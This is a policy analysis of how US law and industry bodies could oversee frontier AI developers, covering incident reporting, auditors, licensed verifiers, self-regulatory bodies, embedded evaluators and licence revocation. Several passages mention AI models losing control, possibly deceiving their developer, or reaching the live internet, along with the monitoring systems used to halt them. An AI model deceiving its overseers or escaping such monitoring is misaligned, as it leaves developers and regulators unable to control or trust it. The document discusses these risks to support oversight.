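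The incident also shows how the reporting rules differ. SB 53 and Anthropic's proposal make loss of control reportable only if it causes death or injury. Under either, the September incident would probably have qualified only if the model had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act has no injury requirement for loss of control and would arguably have required a report within 72 hours. OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, but a less open company could have kept it secret.

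OpenAI has since made it quicker to stop a model. In August, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system identifying a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A model could therefore have kept working for about an hour. By November, 凤凰网 reports, a central "Control Room" could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and related runs would pause automatically if monitoring found that a model had reached the live internet. An inspector could time such a halt in a drill.

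OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These reviews resemble the approval requirement in the six-part design. A regulator could check that each review took place before access changed.

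It also improves on the company's earlier rule. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model needed safeguards during development only if it reached a "Critical" capability threshold. That rule worked only if an evaluation correctly recognised the danger, whereas the new review happens at a change of stage regardless of what evaluations have found. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

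OpenAI adopted all these measures by choice. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses its legal obligations, and its Preparedness Framework can go beyond them. If OpenAI described its internal reviews only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that SB 53's duty to follow a published framework doesn't cover those reviews. A statute requiring the reviews would remove that argument.

Other developers did not follow OpenAI's August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause. Anthropic may have been right, or it may have missed such behaviour in its own models. An inspector with access to both companies' logs would have had a much better chance than the public of finding out which was true.

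### Secrecy, speed and vague scope

Developers can object that an inventory of internal systems would reveal their research plans. A regulator's copy would also be an attractive target for spies. Kwon and Casper accept that companies have legitimate secrets but point out that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators already handle such information. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to developers' reports to officials with a specific need.

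It would be better to keep the full inventory on the developer's own computers, where inspectors would read it and take away only a summary, such as the number of systems with each kind of permission. The inventory could omit the developer's most valuable secrets, because it doesn't need to explain how the company trained its models. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly recommends giving independent assessors access inside the company to examine agents' monitoring, permissions and alignment.

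Good evidence supports the objection about speed. OpenAI says its new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. At that rate, a developer that spent $1 billion on such compute would pay another $200 million. Waiting periods could be a greater burden. Under a 90-day wait, a company that produced a new internal version every 30 days would always be using one three versions behind its latest.

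Some of this burden is unavoidable, but regulators can limit it by matching the duties to what each model is allowed to do. A model that drafts emails needs little more than an entry in the inventory, while an agent that can alter training code needs approval and close monitoring. However, American rules would not slow foreign competitors, which is a good reason to begin with a short waiting period or none.

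Vague scope is the easiest of the three problems to reduce. Kwon and Casper compare two kinds of trigger. One is based on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This is well targeted but depends heavily on the company's own description. The other is a mechanical threshold, such as the total computing a model uses while it runs. Officials can verify this, but it may not track danger closely.

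A law could apply the approval and logging duties to any model that has permission to change training code, start large runs or control important infrastructure, and to any model that uses more than a set amount of computing in a month. Company records show both permissions and computing use. If a harmless model qualified only because it was heavily used, the developer would just have some extra paperwork.

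The combination would still miss a powerful model that a few people used sparingly and without special permissions. For example, three executives could ask it each week how to gain control of a market or influence an election, and the computing bill would hardly change. Officials would probably learn of this only from a whistleblower.

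## Who checks compliance: regulators, auditors and industry bodies

Regulators who relied on whistleblowers would learn of many breaches late or not at all, so someone outside the company has to check its compliance regularly. A government can station its own examiners at the company. It can make the company hire an auditor or an independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed private assessor. Or it can leave most of the checking to a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry-funded body that enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision.

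| | Who appoints the checker | Access | Report | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Resident examiner** (banks, nuclear plants) | A government agency | Nearly everything, at any time | To the agency; confidential for banks, mostly public for nuclear plants | Orders, fines, loss of a licence |
| **Hired auditor** (FRONTIER Act) | The developer | Whatever the audit reasonably needs | Yearly; the developer publishes a redacted copy | Fines or a court order, if the government acts |
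| **Licensed IVO** (FRONTIER Act) | The developer, from the licensed organisations | Unredacted records, staff and systems | At least every six months, to the government and the developer | Recommended corrections; referral of imminent danger within 72 hours |
| **SRO** (Thomas's design) | The SRO, using its own staff | The developer's practices throughout a model's life | To the SRO | Extra tests or monitoring from the SRO; suspension or large fines from the supervising agency |

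### Government examiners inside the company

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and bank regulators keep teams at the largest banks. The companies don't choose who inspects them. A regulator could similarly place six examiners at a frontier developer, where they might read the logs of internal AI agents, sit in on release decisions and question staff. If they found that a team had skipped a required test, their agency could order the developer to run it.

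Examiners who spend years with the same company's staff can start to see problems as the company does, which is one form of regulatory capture. An internal review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009 found its examiners too deferential to large banks. To counter capture, the nuclear regulator reassigns inspectors after about seven years.

Examiners can also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not made the bank act quickly enough. An AI regulator should therefore give each finding a deadline and decide in advance what happens if the company misses it.

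Expertise is a harder problem because of the government's pay rules. Thomas puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year and says that Congress does not write laws allowing civil servants to earn that much. Thirty examiners at that salary, six for each of five developers, would cost about $30 million a year, which the developers could easily cover through fees.

The Institute for Security and Technology also thinks the small number of frontier developers, roughly five, favours assessment by the government. It argues that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. The argument appears in its analysis of a blueprint for federal law that OpenAI published in June 2026. Under the blueprint, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate frontier models before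 release but could not block them. A developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline, so understaffing at CAISI would not delay releases.

OpenAI's blueprint would override state AI laws and require third-party audits, although no certified assessors exist yet. The Institute warns that Congress could remove the state laws years before their federal replacement can work.

### Auditors that the company hires

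Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor would need access to people who understand the safety of frontier models, but would not need a licence. The developer could insist that the auditor read documents on the developer's premises, and could restrict note-taking.

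The auditor would report whether the developer had substantially complied with its safety framework, explain any material departures and assess its internal controls. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Departing from the framework would breach the bill, so the Attorney General could use the audit as evidence for a fine or a court order, though neither would be automatic.

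The bill contradicts itself on who sees the full audit report. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access only to the redacted version, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. Congress should give both officials the full report, because they can't judge whether a redaction is justified without seeing what it covers.

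From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this as the first such requirement in any state.

A developer that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. These rules prevent crude bribery, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

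In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for providing it with consulting and other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress set up a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, banned many kinds of consulting for audit clients and required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audits would have neither a board to inspect the auditors nor compulsory rotation.

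Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a stronger remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

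Because there are so few frontier developers, a federal agency could easily assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. Repeating part of the auditors' work would also be feasible where they checked access records or release dates, but much harder where they gave an opinion on a company's controls.

### Following a framework and having a good one

If a developer's framework promises outside testers four weeks with each new model, an auditor can check the dates to confirm that they got it. A compliance auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is adequate, including whether four weeks is long enough, so the developer could make a clean audit more likely by promising only two.

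Compliance can still depend on a difficult technical judgement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined part of a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a framework requires extra safeguards above a threshold, an auditor can't confirm compliance without deciding whether a model has crossed it.

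### Licensed verification organisations

The FRONTIER Act gives the question of adequacy to IVOs, which would assess only the very large developers. The process would run as follows:

1. An organisation applies for a licence with a plan setting out its tests, metrics and staff. The Under Secretary has to find that it is independent of the AI industry and that the plan is adequate.
2. The developer hires one of the licensed organisations. The IVO can subcontract specialised work, such as biology tests, but remains responsible for it.
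3. The developer gives the IVO prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It can impose security rules, and the IVO must describe any serious limits on its access in its report.
4. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the government gets it before the developer can press for changes.
5. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will carry out the recommended corrections. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on the response.
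6. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

If an IVO decides between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must send a supplementary report within seven days. If it determines that inadequate safeguards on a model pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Both deadlines start when the IVO makes its determination, so an IVO could spend a month weighing worrying evidence and still meet them. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by setting a time limit for investigations.

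Judging adequacy is much harder than meeting these deadlines, because the standard in the bill is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an IVO values a model's benefits at $50 billion and the cost of a catastrophe at $10 trillion. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 1 in 100 the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody has a test that can reliably distinguish these two probabilities.

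The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for one kind of risk, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A licence can establish that an assessor is honest and competent, but even a competent assessor would lack an established method for measuring this risk. An IVO could still judge whether a company investigates warnings properly, or whether its monitoring covers every internal agent.

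The bill is also vague about what happens after a bad report. Section 5 fines a developer up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing access or missing its own deadlines, but sets no fine for inadequate safeguards. A developer could respond with a weak plan, and the IVO would record that it considered the plan weak. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap, though the phrase may refer only to failings of the IVOs. Congress should explicitly require a very large developer to correct a serious weakness within a fixed time or persuade the Under Secretary that the IVO is wrong.

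Developers would choose among IVOs with different methods, so they could pick the least demanding one. The main protection against this is that an IVO could lose its licence if models it had passed turned out to be inadequately safeguarded. The Government Accountability Office would also report to Congress every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and threats to their independence.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* is more favourable to competition. It proposes that government authorise several private bodies. A developer could voluntarily join one in return for protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse. Competition might produce better tests and lower costs. But since any authorised body could provide this protection, developers would have a strong reason to choose the least demanding one. The proposal would therefore depend heavily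 on its safeguards against bodies lowering their standards to attract developers.

The FRONTIER Act protects assessors from lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for deaths or serious injuries, and would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused them. This would encourage organisations to enter a market where one mistake might otherwise bankrupt them, but it would also remove an important reason to be careful. A cap on liability for negligence would be a better compromise.

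If too few experts want to become IVOs, the system may never start. A very large developer doesn't have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client, or 90 days after the developer becomes very large, whichever is later. If nobody qualified, the largest companies would still need a yearly compliance audit, but nobody would have to assess whether their frameworks were adequate. The bill should let the Under Secretary appoint government assessors if no suitable IVO is available after two years.

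### Thomas's self-regulatory organisation

Thomas proposes an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Any developer with a model trained on at least 10^26 FLOP would have to join. Foreign developers would have to follow the body's rules but would have no vote.

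Members would elect the industry's representatives on the board. To limit industry capture, independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA's board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones, and the supervising agency could veto the choice.

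The SRO would propose rules, and the agency would approve them or send them back. If members wrote only a minimal set, the agency could request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was poor. SRO staff would examine members' practices, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models used only internally would also have to pass safety evaluations. A member that disputed a finding could appeal to the board, then the agency, then a federal court.

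A charge on companies that supply computing power would pay for all this and let the SRO offer engineers $1 million a year without relying on Congress for money. Thomas expects the charge to dilute any one developer's influence, but it would do so only partly, because Google is both a developer and a large supplier of computing power, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in developers. Thomas therefore proposes that the law set a minimum and a maximum charge. The minimum is the more important protection against companies that want to underfund their regulator.

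Thomas describes other versions that have circulated since June 2026. In a white paper, Google proposed an SRO modelled on FINRA, which it called a FARO. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision and wanted it working before the end of the year. He imagined winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, on its board. Thomas would prefer people with political judgement and experience of challenging companies, since technical staff would draft the rules.

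In July, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent frontier AI regulator modelled on FINRA. It would report to the SEC, which has long experience of supervising self-regulatory organisations. But Thomas points out that the SEC lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to evaluate cyber or biological threats, and he would build the supervisor around CAISI's evaluators instead. He also criticises the existing proposals for not explaining who would check compliance and what would happen if a developer contested a decision.

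FINRA's record may not predict how an AI body would perform, because FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and an AI body might have ten. In a group that small, each company would know which rules hurt which rival. Thomas sees this as an advantage because some member will usually want a rule enforced against the others. But ten companies could also agree more easily than 3,000 to keep the rules light for everyone, so the independent majority and the agency's power to write rules are essential.

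### Cato's objections and its smaller bodies

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that an SRO would stay private, citing the history of securities regulation. Under a 1934 law, exchanges largely governed themselves, and the SEC's chairman said that government would keep a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Gaps in the exchanges' performance led Congress to expand the SEC's powers in 1975, and the agency gradually took over more of the decisions. Cato calls this federalisation and accepts that some of it was justified.

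Cato also points out that the Constitution bars Congress from giving coercive power to a private body without government supervision. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that could keep a developer out of the market would need similar review. That would slow the body down, and speed was a main reason for having it.

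These objections apply more to a large, independent SRO than to Thomas's design, in which the agency must already approve every rule and can hear appeals. Thomas's SRO might well end up closely supervised, but it could still be worth having if it employed experts whom a government agency could not.

Cato would create several specialised private bodies, each under an existing agency. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set common minimum standards so that developers could not benefit from taking their models to the most lenient body. The government could suspend a deployment or exclude a company, but a private body could do so only after an agency had promptly reviewed its decision.

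Specialists would probably make better biology tests than a general body. But much of what a developer does affects more than one kind of risk. The same access controls protect a model that could design a virus and one that could attack a power grid, so several specialised bodies might each ask for the same logs. Loss of control doesn't clearly fall under any existing agency. A single lead examiner for each company, who could call on the specialised bodies for tests, would avoid most of the duplication.

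### Assessors already working at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some developers have voluntarily let in outside assessors. Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, had argued that testing a finished model is too late. According to its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model.

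METR had already tried a review of this broader kind at several companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the exercise as "entity-based rather than model-specific", and METR planned to repeat it periodically instead of waiting for product releases. The companies shared their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI, but they decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

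On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a closer arrangement that gives a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared them to the resident examiners at large banks.

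In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably between the two companies and among OpenAI's assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe the terms for Apollo, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes those for Transluce.

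| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team and time** | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| **Access** | Company laptops and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, with selected evaluations and transcripts |
| **What the company can keep out** | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
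| **What the assessor can still tell the public** | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | What access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. METR's first OpenAI assessment covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz reasonably compares this to contract work.

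OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The most serious restriction is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, since the public has almost no other source of information about them. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance.

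Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports. Two days before its announcement, Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets.

METR's first report from inside Anthropic shows how much a developer can redact even without a veto. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the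 evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

That is a legitimate reason, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. The FRONTIER Act would let officials read an IVO's unredacted report and supporting material. The Under Secretary could also review a disputed redaction within 30 days, although the bill doesn't expressly require the developer to remove it afterwards. These powers would let the government see a company's real secrets while the company kept them from its competitors.

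*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Money is a smaller concern, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Rules on personal relationships, like those for accountants, would deal with part of the problem.

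Gyges's point about authority is stronger, because Anthropic can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. A law could fix this by making access compulsory, as section 5 of the FRONTIER Act would for the largest developers.

Deep access also makes the assessor a target for spies. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May attackers tried to reach internal data through an exposed part of its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive but considers both incidents near-misses. Assessors who can read a developer's research should meet the same security standard as the developer's staff, and working on the developer's premises and computers makes this easier.

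More companies will soon need assessors. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, developers pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

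## Suspending or revoking a licence without testing models

An auditor's finding changes little if the developer can ignore it without serious consequences. A licensing authority could go further than a fine by suspending or revoking the developer's permission to operate. No American law yet gives an authority that power over frontier developers, but regulators already have it over nuclear sites, airlines, banks and laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. In all four fields, organisations have lost permission to operate because of how they behaved, without anyone testing a product.

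### Nine grounds and the evidence for them

A licence for frontier developers could list the following grounds, each of which has a parallel in at least one of the older regimes.

| Ground | What would prove it | Parallel in existing law |
|---|---|---|
| **False statement to the regulator** | The statement, set beside internal records from the same date | Nuclear licences: a material false statement in an application |
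| **Concealed or late incident report** | Logs and messages that show when staff knew | Pathogen laboratories: failure to meet the programme's requirements |
| **Security fault not repaired by the deadline** | The deadline, and a successful repeat of the original attack | Banks: breach of a written condition or agreement |
| **Refusing access to inspectors** | A dated record of each request and reply | UK banks: a firm must be open to effective supervision |
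| **Unapproved change of control** | Share registers and voting agreements | Pathogen laboratories: a change of owner needs approval first |
| **Unfit senior officer** | Convictions, earlier rulings and the officer's own messages | Banks: dishonesty, or wilful disregard for the bank's safety |
| **Repeated breach** | Earlier orders against the company | Banks: breach of an existing order |
| **Activity outside the licence** | Hardware records compared with the licence's terms | Pathogen laboratories: registration covers a specific place, agents and activities |
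| **Unpaid fees or lost insurance** | Payment records, or the insurer's notice of cancellation | Nuclear licences: missed payments into a clean-up fund |

An investigator can prove most of these from dated records, but two of them can require model evaluations. If a developer tells the regulator that its model can't help anyone design a virus, someone may have to test the model to disprove this, unless the developer's own results already contradict it. And to enforce a licence that forbids training "dangerous" models, a regulator must decide which models are dangerous. Drafters can avoid the second problem by stating the licence's limits in terms of training compute, locations and permissions.

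Existing laws also allow revocation on much broader grounds. The aviation title of the U.S. Code lets the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revoke a certificate if an investigation shows that safety and the public interest require it. The pathogen rules in the Code of Federal Regulations allow revocation whenever it is necessary to protect public health and safety. The nuclear chapter of the U.S. Code allows it for any condition that would have justified refusing to grant the licence.

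Copying these clauses into an AI law would bring back model evaluations, because an authority could hardly decide that public safety requires shutting down a developer without some idea of what its models can do. A legislature that wants to avoid this should limit revocation to listed misconduct and handle imminent danger through a separate emergency power.

### Conduct that cost organisations their permission

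A missed payment is sometimes enough for a regulator to suspend or revoke a licence. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *In the Matter of Safety Light Corporation* (2005) concerns a Pennsylvania company with about thirty employees that made glowing signs with tritium, a radioactive gas. Cleaning up its site would have cost $50 million to $120 million, which the company couldn't guarantee, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let it pay $7,000 to $9,000 a month into a clean-up fund instead. In 2003 the company missed nine payments in eleven months and spent the money on wages and suppliers.

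In December 2004, the Commission suspended both of the company's licences with immediate effect, although a four-month inspection completed in November had found that the company was adequately following the rules. The company paid all its arrears by the end of December. The Board still upheld the immediate effect of the suspension because the managers had known about the payments and chosen not to make them. That made the breach "willful", even if they had only been trying to save the business. The same excuse would probably fail for a developer that postponed a security repair to pay for a product launch.

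Texas A&M University lost permission to work with listed pathogens and toxins in 2007 after concealing a laboratory worker's illness. The worker had fallen ill after exposure to the bacterium Brucella in 2006, but the university told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) only in April 2007, after a watchdog group started asking questions. According to AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007), inspectors then found numerous serious deficiencies. The CDC stopped the Brucella work within days and the rest on 30 June. Campus Safety Magazine's *CDC Temporarily Halts Bioterrorism Research at Texas A&M* (2007) reported that the order affected five laboratories and 120 employees.

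The work was still on hold the following February, when the university agreed to pay $1 million. The new president had proposed the large fine so that work could resume sooner, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008). Government rules allowed fines of up to $500,000 per violation, and officials had counted over a dozen violations, so the maximum was above $6 million. The suspension evidently put more pressure on the university than the fine did. The CDC had also threatened permanent revocation, according to The EDU Ledger's *CDC Suspends Texas A&M Bioweapons Research*.

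The American airline ValuJet stopped flying in June 1996 under an agreement with the FAA, the month after one of its jets crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. An intensive inspection found serious failings in how the airline maintained its aircraft and supervised its contractors. The FAA didn't need to find anything wrong with the type of aircraft, and other airlines continued to fly it. ValuJet resumed flights that September after changing its procedures.

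Banking law focuses more on who runs the firm. The Federal Reserve's *Termination of Status as Insured Depository Institution* reproduces the statute under which a US bank can lose its deposit insurance for unsafe practices, breaking the law or breaching a written agreement with its regulator. Few banks could keep their depositors without this insurance, although it is separate from the bank's licence. Regulators can also remove an individual banker, but they must show that the banker committed misconduct, that it harmed the bank or its depositors or benefited the banker, and that it involved either personal dishonesty or wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

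Britain instead sets threshold conditions that a bank must meet for as long as it operates. The bank must have adequate resources, be fit and proper, and be capable of effective supervision. A regulator can cancel its permission if it fails a condition or is likely to. An AI law could usefully copy the supervision condition, which would cover a developer whose logs were too poor for inspectors to tell what its internal agents had done. Under a similar rule in the American banking statute, regulators can temporarily stop an activity that has left a bank's records too incomplete for them to judge its finances.

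A case from Malta shows the danger of acting on an accusation. In November 2018, the European Central Bank withdrew the licence of Pilatus Bank, months after US prosecutors charged its owner and chairman with evading sanctions on Iran. The prosecutors dropped the case in 2020 because they had failed to disclose evidence properly. European judges still upheld the withdrawal in 2022 under European law, which has its own test of whether a bank's owners are suitable. An AI authority should be able to suspend an officer who faces a serious charge, but should wait for proof before revoking the company's licence.

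### Revocation grounds in two AI texts

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets out six findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke an independent verification organisation's licence. Anthropic's framework lists four violations that would let an agency seek fines, block a developer's new models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

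| Text | Ground | Needs a judgement about a model? |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | The assessor's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate | No |
| | It departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work | No |
| | It loses its independence from the AI industry | No |
| | Models it verified are not adequately safeguarded | Yes |
| | New technology has made its methods obsolete | Yes, about current models in general |
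| | It breaks its other duties under the bill | Mostly no |
| **Anthropic** | The developer has not published the required reports or evaluations | No |
| | The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest | No |
| | The evaluator had too little time or access | Mostly no |
| | The developer's or evaluator's report finds a significant catastrophic risk | Yes, but the report has already made it |

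Under an exception to the bill's fourth ground, an assessor keeps its licence if it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and the model remained unsafe only because the developer didn't carry out the remedy. This is fair to the assessor, but it is odd that the bill lets an assessor lose its licence over a dangerous model when the developer that built the model has no licence and faces only fines, court orders and emergency restrictions.

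The bill is also too rigid. Read literally, its sixth ground would require revocation if an assessor sent in one supplementary report a day late. Section 5 sets no deadline for a developer to replace an assessor that loses its licence, so a trivial breach could leave one of the largest developers without any assessment for months. Congress should let the Under Secretary impose a fine or a suspension first.

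Anthropic's fourth violation is a clever way to limit the agency's discretion. One of the framework's optional safeguards would bar the agency from acting on its own view of a model's risk, leaving it to act only on the listed violations. The agency would read the developer's risk report and the independent evaluation, and act if either the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk. This would require few technical staff, but the agency couldn't act if both had missed a significant risk, and a developer would have even more reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and assigning the best ones at random, which would help.

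### A hidden theft, from notice to appeal

Suppose a developer holds a licence under a law that combines the best parts of the older regimes. In January, penetration testers find that contractors can copy model weights without a second person's approval. The authority sets a repair deadline of 15 March and later extends it to 15 April. The developer misses both deadlines because its managers have moved the engineers to a product launch.

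Meanwhile, on 3 March, the security team confirms that an intruder has copied the weights of a frontier model. The licence requires a report within 72 hours, but the chief executive decides to keep quiet until a round of fundraising closes. An inspector finds the theft in the network logs on 20 April, when the report is 45 days late. The case could then go through seven steps:

1. **Notice.** The authority lists the facts, the rules it believes the developer broke and the action it proposes. It doesn't have to prove anything yet. In nuclear cases, *Orders*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the company 20 days to admit or deny each allegation under oath, and the AI law could do the same.
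2. **Chance to cure.** US administrative law generally gives a licence holder an opportunity to comply before an agency starts to withdraw its licence, except where the breach was wilful or public safety requires faster action. The developer has to show that it has repaired the fault, and the inspector repeats the original attack to check. It can't cure the concealment, since a report in April does nothing for the people it should have warned in March.
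3. **Conditions.** The authority orders two-person approval for every copy of the weights, places an inspector in the security team and forbids larger training runs until the repair is complete. If the developer objects, the authority has to show that the breaches probably happened and that the conditions address them.
4. **Suspension.** The authority can suspend the licence at once if it has "adequate evidence" of a wilful breach. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board compares this standard to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. The developer must offer evidence that the order rests on suspicion or error, but the authority still has to persuade the judge. The chief executive's messages would probably be enough.
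5. **Hearing.** The authority must now prove its case on the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in US administrative hearings. It presents the logs, the messages and the missed deadlines. The developer can call witnesses and argue, for instance, that the security team never told the chief executive.
6. **Revocation.** The authority should also have to explain why a lesser penalty would not be enough. Existing laws don't always require this, though the board that hears American aviation appeals can replace a revocation with a fine.
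7. **Appeal.** An independent board reviews the decision, and then a court. By the time the case reaches the court, the developer has to show that the decision was unlawful or lacked substantial evidence.

A quick appeal matters more to AI developers than to most licence holders. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion would lose about $27 million for each day a suspension stopped all its sales. Aviation law handles this well. The holder has 48 hours to challenge the claim that an emergency exists, and the board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60 days. In banking, the two notice periods before a hearing on deposit insurance normally add up to at least 60 days. The pathogen rules offer the weakest protection, because under *Administrative review* in the Code of Federal Regulations, an appeal goes to the head of the same department that made the decision,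 and a revocation stays in force in the meantime.

On these facts, the authority should probably suspend new training and new releases, remove the chief executive and leave existing services running. Revocation would punish thousands of employees for a decision by a few managers. Similarly, the U.S. Code's rule on fraud in aircraft parts lets the FAA keep a company's certificate valid if the company otherwise qualifies and the wrongdoer owns no part of it. If the developer's new managers missed a third deadline, the case for revocation would be much stronger.

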